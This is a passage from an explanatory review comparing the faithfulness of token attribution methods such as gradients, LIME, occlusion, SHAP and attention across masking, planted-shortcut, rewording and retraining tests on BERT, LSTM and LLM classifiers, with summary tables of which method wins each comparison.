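| Saliency gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores rank second on soft sufficiency, and the two attributions that keep the most words are far ahead of the rest. The evidence for a bias in soft comprehensiveness is much weaker, because random scores blank out about four times as many words as DeepLIFT there but rate slightly lower.

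The same problem may affect the diagnosticity results. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 average 0.5, while the averages of real attributions vary by method. Some of the pairs Zhao and Aletras compared could therefore differ in how much information is removed as well as in faithfulness.

The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

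Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and m is the number of tokens. For example, suppose one attribution has the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.5, and a second has their squares, which average 0.325. With π = 0.5, α is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the two become identical. The paper repeats the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the curve. It uses 15 random samples at each value, for a total of 285 perturbed inputs for each metric and predicted token.

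Scale can still affect the results after researchers equalize the average, unless they rescale the scores first. If a method halves the first four scores, their proportions stay the same, but the correction turns them into about 0.69, 0.57, 0.41 and 0.34, which are much closer together than the original scores.

After the correction, random scores rank last on soft sufficiency when averaged over five datasets, for both Llama and Mistral, a model of similar size. This is strong evidence that the correction works for that metric. On soft comprehensiveness, random scores still beat several real methods. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, they averaged 0.377, compared with 0.370 for DeepLIFT and 0.366 for integrated gradients. According to the paper, real methods do better than random scores mainly when π is above 0.5, and it is unclear whether this is because the methods rank the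 top words wrongly or because the models need more context.

Grad-ELLM has the best average soft comprehensiveness on both of the smaller models, but its lead is not reliable. On one of them its average is 0.919, which includes a score of 2.398 on BoolQ. Scores can exceed 1 because the metric divides by the effect of blanking out the entire input, which may be small. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average drops to 0.550, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. The number of model layers Grad-ELLM uses was also tuned on these same metrics for each dataset and model, while most competing methods ran with default settings.

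## Which attribution methods come out as most faithful

Studies that compare attribution methods reach different conclusions about which is most faithful. Atanasova and colleagues favour gradient-based methods, but in Zhou and Shah's deletion tests, plain gradients came last among the standard methods and LIME came first. Other methods come first in tests that plant a known cue, reword the text or retrain a classifier on selected words. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what earns a high score on each test, and some comes from using the same name for different calculations.

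### Gradients ahead on a masking test

Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT, CNN and LSTM classifiers (an LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text token by token). The tasks were e-SNLI, sentiment in tweets, and sentiment in film reviews averaging 835 tokens. They trained each model from five random seeds and averaged the results.

The study tests occlusion, LIME, a sampled version of Shapley values, and three gradient-based methods: the saliency gradient; input × gradient, which multiplies each derivative by the corresponding number in the embedding; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass. For each gradient-based method, it tests both the mean and the vector length of a token's values.

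Atanasova and colleagues measure faithfulness by masking the top-ranked 0%, 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of the tokens and recording the classifier's performance at each level. The score is the area under this curve. Their results treat a smaller area as better, since performance should drop sharply early on if the masked tokens were the ones the model relied on. Their printed formula uses the loss of performance, which would make a larger area better, so the reported values must be based on the performance that remains. The table gives the areas, rounded to whole numbers.

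| Attribution | BERT: e-SNLI | BERT: films | BERT: tweets | CNN: e-SNLI | CNN: films | CNN: tweets | LSTM: e-SNLI | LSTM: films | LSTM: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency gradient, length | 38 | 49 | 39 | 34 | 49 | 36 | 38 | 36 | 37 |
| Input × gradient, length | 37 | 50 | 37 | 32 | 49 | 36 | 38 | 36 | 37 |
| Guided backpropagation, length | 38 | 49 | 39 | 34 | 50 | 36 | 38 | 36 | 37 |
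| Input × gradient, mean | 57 | 64 | 56 | 47 | 62 | 64 | 50 | 44 | 49 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 53 | 68 | 58 | 48 | 67 | 45 | 44 | 46 | 44 |
| LIME | 48 | 59 | 42 | 56 | 59 | 66 | 52 | 44 | 55 |
| Occlusion | 55 | 69 | 52 | 54 | 60 | 61 | 55 | 45 | 49 |
| Shapley sampling | 56 | 66 | 53 | 52 | 60 | 65 | 51 | 44 | 54 |

Scoring each token by the length of its gradient vector beat LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling on faithfulness in all nine combinations of model and task. Gradients also take little computation. With BERT, occlusion needed about 12 times as much as gradients on e-SNLI and about 120 times as much on the film reviews.

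The result for BERT on film reviews is much weaker than the others. The best gradient score was 49.05, compared with 49.26 for random scores, and the gradient results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 9. Occlusion did almost 20 points worse than random. The published table has only one row of random results, apparently for BERT, so the CNN and the LSTM are hard to compare with chance. One entry is also suspicious, because Shapley sampling and random scores have exactly the same area and standard deviation on e-SNLI.

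Throughout the table, the attributions that do well are those that ignore whether a word counts for or against the class. On e-SNLI with BERT, for example, the length version of input × gradient was the best of all, while the mean version was no better than random. The mean of the saliency gradient, which the table leaves out, looks like an exception because it always comes within 0.6 points of the length version. That would be expected if the software took absolute values before averaging, which would remove the signs. The success of gradient methods in this study may therefore come more from ignoring signs than from using gradients.

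It is unclear why signed attributions should do worse. An accurate signed attribution ranks supporting words at the top and opposing words at the bottom, so masking from the top should lower performance faster. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging a token's many values smooths out the differences between them. That cannot explain the results for LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling, which did not need averaging.

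Zhou and Shah's plain gradient score is also a vector length, so the same calculation did worst in their study and very well in this one. Both studies remove words, so the conflict can't be explained as one between deletion metrics and another kind of test. But comprehensiveness falls when removing a word that opposes the predicted class raises that class's probability, and an unsigned score can rank such words near the top. A measure of classification performance registers only changes of class, so it is less sensitive to these misplaced words. The studies also used different models and removal operators, and Ju and colleagues found that changing the operator was enough to change which method scored best.

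Atanasova and colleagues generally recommend gradients, based on faithfulness and other properties. Their overall score averages five properties, including agreement with human highlights and how well the attribution scores predict the model's confidence. LIME had the highest overall score in two of the nine combinations.

### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Researchers can evaluate attributions without removing words if they know in advance which tokens a model relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) plant a shortcut so that they know this. They want to know whether attributions would help a developer find classifier faults like one that earlier researchers found in BERT models trained on IMDB. Those models largely ignored the text of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

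A "3" on its own does not make a review negative, so a realistic test needs shortcuts with more than one token. The study uses three types, built from artificial tokens that do not occur in the original data. Call two of them A and B:

- **Single token:** A means one label and B means the other.
- **Token in context:** A or B determines the label only if a third artificial token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both A and B are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

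The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose the type of shortcut that the attributions should reveal.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions, and set the labels to match it. Add these texts to the original training data, making it 20% larger. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same architecture on the original data. They should do about equally well on ordinary test texts.
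4. Check that the first model gets close to 100% on the shortcut test set and that the second does no better than chance.
5. Compute attributions for the first model's predictions on the shortcut test set.
6. Measure how highly each attribution method ranks the planted tokens.

For the shortcuts that need two tokens, Bastings and colleagues also inserted only one of the tokens into some ordinary training texts, without changing the labels. This discourages the model from relying on one token without the other and makes the artificial tokens less unusual in the training data.

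The main measure is precision. If G is the set of k planted tokens in a text, then

precision = |top(k) ∩ G| / k

averaged over all the texts. The second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to go to find every planted token. A method that ranks one token of a pair first and the other thirteenth has a precision of 0.5 and a rank of 13 on that text.

The study uses SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Every model trained on mixed data learned its planted shortcut, scoring at least 99.7% on the shortcut test set, compared with 50% for the models trained on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

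### Different winners for BERT and the LSTM

The table averages the published precision over the three datasets. Gradient × input sums the derivatives multiplied by the embedding, so it ranks tokens exactly as the mean version of input × gradient does. Integrated gradients uses a mask token as its baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. LIME makes 3,000 altered copies of each text by replacing words with the unknown-word token.

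| Attribution | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

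The length of the gradient identifies shortcut tokens almost perfectly for BERT, even when a shortcut needs two tokens. Other researchers had dismissed this method because it gives no negative scores. For the LSTM, it typically finds one token of a pair and misses the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its layers have residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, but they did not test this.

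These results partly support Atanasova and colleagues' findings. In both studies, the length of the gradient did well for BERT, while gradient × input, summed or averaged, did poorly. The studies disagree about the LSTM, where gradient × input was among the best methods at finding planted tokens but did badly on the masking test.

The success of unsigned scores on BERT is easier to explain here than on the masking test. The planted tokens are the most influential ones in the text, and precision does not depend on whether an attribution shows the direction of their influence. Identifying which words count against a prediction would require a different method.

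A method that does well on a simple shortcut can do worse on a harder one. On IMDB, gradient × input found the single-token shortcut every time for the LSTM, but its precision was only 0.35 when the shortcut depended on context. On toxic comments, LIME's precision for BERT fell from 1.00 to 0.59 between the same two tests.

The gradient's mean performs poorly throughout. For BERT on toxic comments with a single planted token, one version ranked the token first in 41% of texts, but the token's mean rank was 48, so its average rank in the other 59% must have been about 81. This is probably because the token has large positive and negative derivatives, whose mean can be strongly negative as easily as strongly positive. A strongly negative mean would put the token near the bottom of the ranking.

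Chan and colleagues' golden set relies on the mean gradient being more faithful than random scores. With BERT on SST-2, the mean gradient ranked the single planted token first about 41% of the time, while a random ranking of a 20-token sentence would do so 5% of the time. The assumption therefore seems safe on average when one token decides the prediction, although it would fail on many individual texts.

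### Settings that change the result

Studies need to report a method's settings as well as its name, because the settings can greatly change the results. With the ordered pair on SST-2, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.71 for BERT when it used the mask baseline and was computed from the model's raw class scores, but 0.10 when it used a padding baseline and was computed from probabilities. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

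Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave the same precision for BERT as gradient × input on all nine tests. This may be because BERT normalizes each embedding before its first layer. Shrinking an embedding towards zero might then hardly change the input to later layers, so the extra steps in integrated gradients would add no information.

LIME depends more on the amount of sampling. On IMDB with an ordered pair, its precision for BERT was 0.44 with 100 altered copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. It also did better in many cases when it replaced words with the unknown-word token instead of the mask token. On SST-2 with the context shortcut, it scored 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because their classifiers saw the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token, which fits the argument that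 classifiers respond unreliably to unfamiliar inputs.

They also use their findings to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found planted single tokens in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time with the mean versions of gradients and integrated gradients. Their findings can explain only part of that low rate, because the mean gradient reached 41% in their own test.

### How certain the planted answer is

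A model that classifies every text in the shortcut test set correctly must be using the shortcut, but it may not be using both tokens of a two-token shortcut. In the context version, every test text contains the third token, so a model that ignored it would still score 100%. For such a model, an attribution that found only A or B would be faithful but have a precision of 0.5. The training data includes ordinary texts with a lone token, which makes this less likely, and LIME's precision of 0.84 for the LSTM on SST-2 suggests that both tokens usually mattered. Running the models on texts that contain only one of the two tokens would test this directly.

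The original words might also contribute to a prediction, for example when a positive review receives the shortcut for "positive". Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label, which makes the planted tokens more clearly responsible for the prediction. The results were very similar.

High precision does not prove that an attribution describes the model either. A procedure that ranked tokens by their rarity in ordinary English would also achieve high precision, because it would put the artificial tokens first without consulting the model. None of the methods in the study works this way. The published figures also come from a single trained copy of each model, so they do not show how much precision varies with the random seed.

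Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient only to someone who uses BERT and suspects that a simple combination of tokens determines the label.

### Ordinary words and sentences as cues

Zhou and Shah plant cues made of ordinary English instead of artificial tokens. They first give each SST text a random label, so the original words no longer predict it, and then alter the text in one of three ways:

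- A short addition puts one word at the start or end, such as "terrible" for one label or "excellent" for the other.
- A long addition uses a sentence, such as "Not worth the money!" or "This is a great movie!"
- A replacement changes common words to fit the label. For example, all articles become "a" for one label and "the" for the other. On average, this changes 27% of the words.

In the symmetric version, texts with either label contain a cue. In the asymmetric version, only texts with one label contain a cue, and the rest are unchanged. The table lists each method's precision, including that of the beam search that Zhou and Shah designed to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

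| Attribution | Word, symmetric | Word, asymmetric | Sentence, symmetric | Sentence, asymmetric | Replacement, symmetric | Replacement, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
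| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The most faithful method depends on the cue. LIME, occlusion and beam search always find the cue when it is a single word. Beam search is clearly best when the cue is a sentence that only one label has. SHAP has the highest precision when the cue consists of many small replacements, and occlusion comes last among the real methods there.

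Occlusion's fall is understandable, because the replaced words are redundant evidence.

Beam search does better with the asymmetric sentence because removing it turns the text into a typical example of the other label. In the symmetric version, removing the sentence leaves a text with no cue, and the classifier never saw such texts in training. Zhou and Shah conclude that some kinds of planted cue do not match how comprehensiveness and sufficiency are calculated.

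Which method comes out best also depends on how they summarize the word rankings. Besides precision, they report the position of the lowest-ranked planted word as a fraction of the text's length, where lower is better. For the symmetric sentence, this is 0.37 for gradients and about 0.6 for LIME and occlusion, although both have slightly higher precision than gradients. Gradients are therefore best at finding the whole sentence, while LIME and occlusion rank slightly more of its words at the very top.

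Gradients also look better on the asymmetric single word by this measure. They rank the planted word first only about half of the time, but usually few other words outrank it. Its average position is 0.08 of the text's length, close to the 0.06 of the perfect methods.

The ground truth is less certain for long cues. A classifier needs only "worth" to recognize "Not worth the money!" if no other cue contains that word, but an attribution must rank the whole sentence at the top to get full marks. It must also rank every word in the replacement sets highly, although one "a" or "the" might be enough for the classifier. An attribution could therefore lose precision even if it correctly highlights only the words the model uses. This makes the single-word results the most reliable, and they favour removal-based methods over gradients.

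These results show that the earlier near-perfect results for gradients on BERT do not extend to every single-token cue. The two do not contradict each other, because the cues and classifiers differ.

Unlike deletion metrics, planted tests give an attribution method no score to optimize. But as Zhou and Shah acknowledge, these tests cover only the kinds of reasoning that researchers can induce by altering the data. A planted cue predicts its label perfectly, whereas an ordinary film review may contain dozens of weak and conflicting signs of sentiment. A method that finds a decisive token may not be good at dividing credit among many weak ones. Bastings and colleagues also limit their study to shortcuts made of particular words, partly because a reader would struggle to recognize a grammatical rule from a few highlighted tokens.

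### Stability under small changes of wording

Some researchers test attribution methods by slightly rewording a sentence and checking whether the attributions stay similar, as they reason they should when the meaning barely changes and the prediction stays the same. Ju and colleagues describe one such test, ExplainFooler, in which Sinha and colleagues searched for rewordings that changed the attributions. Changing fewer than 10% of the words on average lowered the rank correlation between the original and new attributions by more than 20%. Sinha and colleagues concluded that LIME and integrated gradients are fragile.

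Ju and colleagues object that the model's reasoning may have changed along with the wording, in which case a faithful attribution should change too. Classifiers can respond very differently to sentences that people find equivalent, and getting the same prediction is only weak evidence that the reasoning is the same. With two classes, even random predictions would match half of the time.

To demonstrate this, they trained a model whose selected words are visible without an attribution method. It has two parts, an extractor that selects some words and a classifier that receives only those words. On SST-2, the extractor selected 20% of the words, and the model's accuracy was 85.6%. They then searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the predicted label but made the selected words as different as possible, counting a word and its synonym as the same.

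With 10% of the words changed, 31.8% of the SST-2 sentences had at least one rewording whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection. With 20% changed, the share rose to 50.5%. A faithful attribution would have to change completely for these rewordings, so a stability test would penalize it.

These percentages are worst cases, because the rewordings were chosen to minimize overlap. The extractor selects only two words in a ten-word sentence, so changing those two selections is enough to eliminate the overlap. Ordinary classifiers also receive the whole sentence, and the words they rely on may change less abruptly. Overlap was greater on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the extractor selected 40% of the words. After 10% of the words changed, overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.43 and 0.52 on the two parts of the MNLI test data, compared with 0.32 on SST-2.

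The experiment does not establish that LIME and integrated gradients are stable, but it removes the main reason for treating every change in their scores as a fault in the methods. Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness. A procedure that always gave the first word the highest score would be perfectly stable when words were replaced with synonyms, but it would reveal nothing about the model.

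Ju and colleagues suggest using classifiers trained to resist small changes in wording and excluding low-confidence predictions. Both steps should make the model's reasoning more likely to stay the same.

Atanasova and colleagues had already tried to measure changes in reasoning directly. They compare a model's internal activations on two texts and check whether texts with similar activations also have similar attributions. They make the same comparison between copies of a model trained from different seeds, and include untrained copies so that some pairs are very different.

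No method did best on both tests. Occlusion was the most consistent between copies of the LSTM on all three tasks, and LIME sometimes did well with the other models. Between texts, LIME and the gradient-based methods had only low to moderate correlations with the activations, and the length versions did better than the mean versions. These tests partly answer Ju and colleagues' objection, but they summarize reasoning as an average over a model's layers and units, and two predictions could have similar averages while depending on different words.

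### Retraining a classifier on the selected words

FRESH, a procedure by Jain and colleagues, avoids testing a classifier on unfamiliar, shortened texts. It trains a new classifier on only the top-ranked words from each text and compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on complete texts. If the attribution method has good sufficiency, the new classifier should do well.

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, found that this is not always true. They studied whether explanations remain faithful when a classifier receives texts newer than its training data. Using BERT and six datasets, they compared eight attribution methods on normalized comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They divided each score by the score for random attributions, so a value above 1 is better than random.

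Scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, was the best method in most cases. On Yelp reviews, it scored more than 2.16 on both metrics, while the second-best method, unscaled attention, reached only 1.60. LIME did not beat random scores, the reverse of its result in Zhou and Shah's study. Both studies use forms of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but their models, datasets and normalization differ. Another possible reason is that LIME needs many altered copies of each text, since its precision on planted tokens depended heavily on the number of copies.

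Zhao and colleagues then trained FRESH classifiers on the top 20% of words according to scaled attention, input × gradient and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of a model's units with their activity on a neutral input. The DeepLIFT classifiers did better than the input × gradient ones and, on AG News, matched the scaled attention ones. Yet DeepLIFT had the worst sufficiency of the three methods, so its classifiers should have done worst.

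The study also measured how often the FRESH classifier reproduced the original model's predictions, whether or not they were correct. On newer Yelp reviews, it did so about 80% of the time with words selected by DeepLIFT, but only about 55% of the time with words selected by input × gradient. Scaled attention usually did best on this test, but DeepLIFT sometimes beat it.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure of faithfulness. The conflict could equally be a reason to distrust FRESH as a test of attributions. The new classifier relies on the selected words because it receives nothing else, but the original classifier may have relied on others. A selection can also reveal the original prediction indirectly, as in the code of full stops and commas that EVAL-X is meant to catch.

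Sufficiency tests the original model on text unlike its training data, while FRESH tests a different model on the kind of text that model was trained on. When the two disagree about DeepLIFT, neither result is enough to determine how faithfully DeepLIFT describes the original classifier. The evidence for scaled attention is stronger, at least for BERT, because it usually did well on both.

### Results on newer language models

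Recent work on language models has not found one method that is consistently the most faithful either. Grad-ELLM's lead on soft comprehensiveness was unreliable, and in Basu and Chakraborty's tests on film-review sentences, gradients often did worse than randomly selected words. The advantage of gradients on BERT may therefore not carry over to models that generate text.

Gradients also require access to a model's weights, so people outside the company that owns a closed model usually cannot compute them, however faithful they might be.

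### The verdicts side by side

The table lists the best method in each comparison. Where a study tested a search that directly optimizes a deletion metric, the table also names the best standard method.

| Study | Model | Test | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | BERT, CNN and LSTM | Masking the top-ranked words and measuring performance | Gradients reduced to a length, most often input × gradient |
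| Zhou and Shah | RoBERTa | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with deletion | Beam search; LIME among standard methods |
| Madsen and colleagues | RoBERTa trained on masked texts | Masking the top-ranked words of SST-2 sentences | Beam search; occlusion among standard methods |
| Bastings and colleagues | BERT | Finding planted artificial tokens | Length of the gradient |
| Bastings and colleagues | LSTM | Finding planted artificial tokens | Several methods tie on single tokens; LIME and integrated gradients lead on context, and gradient × input on order |
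| Zhou and Shah | Classifier retrained on altered SST texts | Finding a planted word | LIME, occlusion and beam search |
| Zhou and Shah | Classifier retrained on altered SST texts | Finding a planted sentence, by precision | LIME and occlusion if both labels have a cue; beam search if only one does |
| Zhou and Shah | Classifier retrained on altered SST texts | Finding replaced words, by precision | SHAP |
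| Atanasova and colleagues | LSTM | Consistency between copies with similar activations | Occlusion |
| Zhao and colleagues | BERT | Normalized comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Scaled attention |
| Zhao and colleagues | BERT | Retraining on the selected words | Usually scaled attention, sometimes DeepLIFT |
| *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral | Soft comprehensiveness with equal amounts of text kept | Grad-ELLM, by an unreliable margin |
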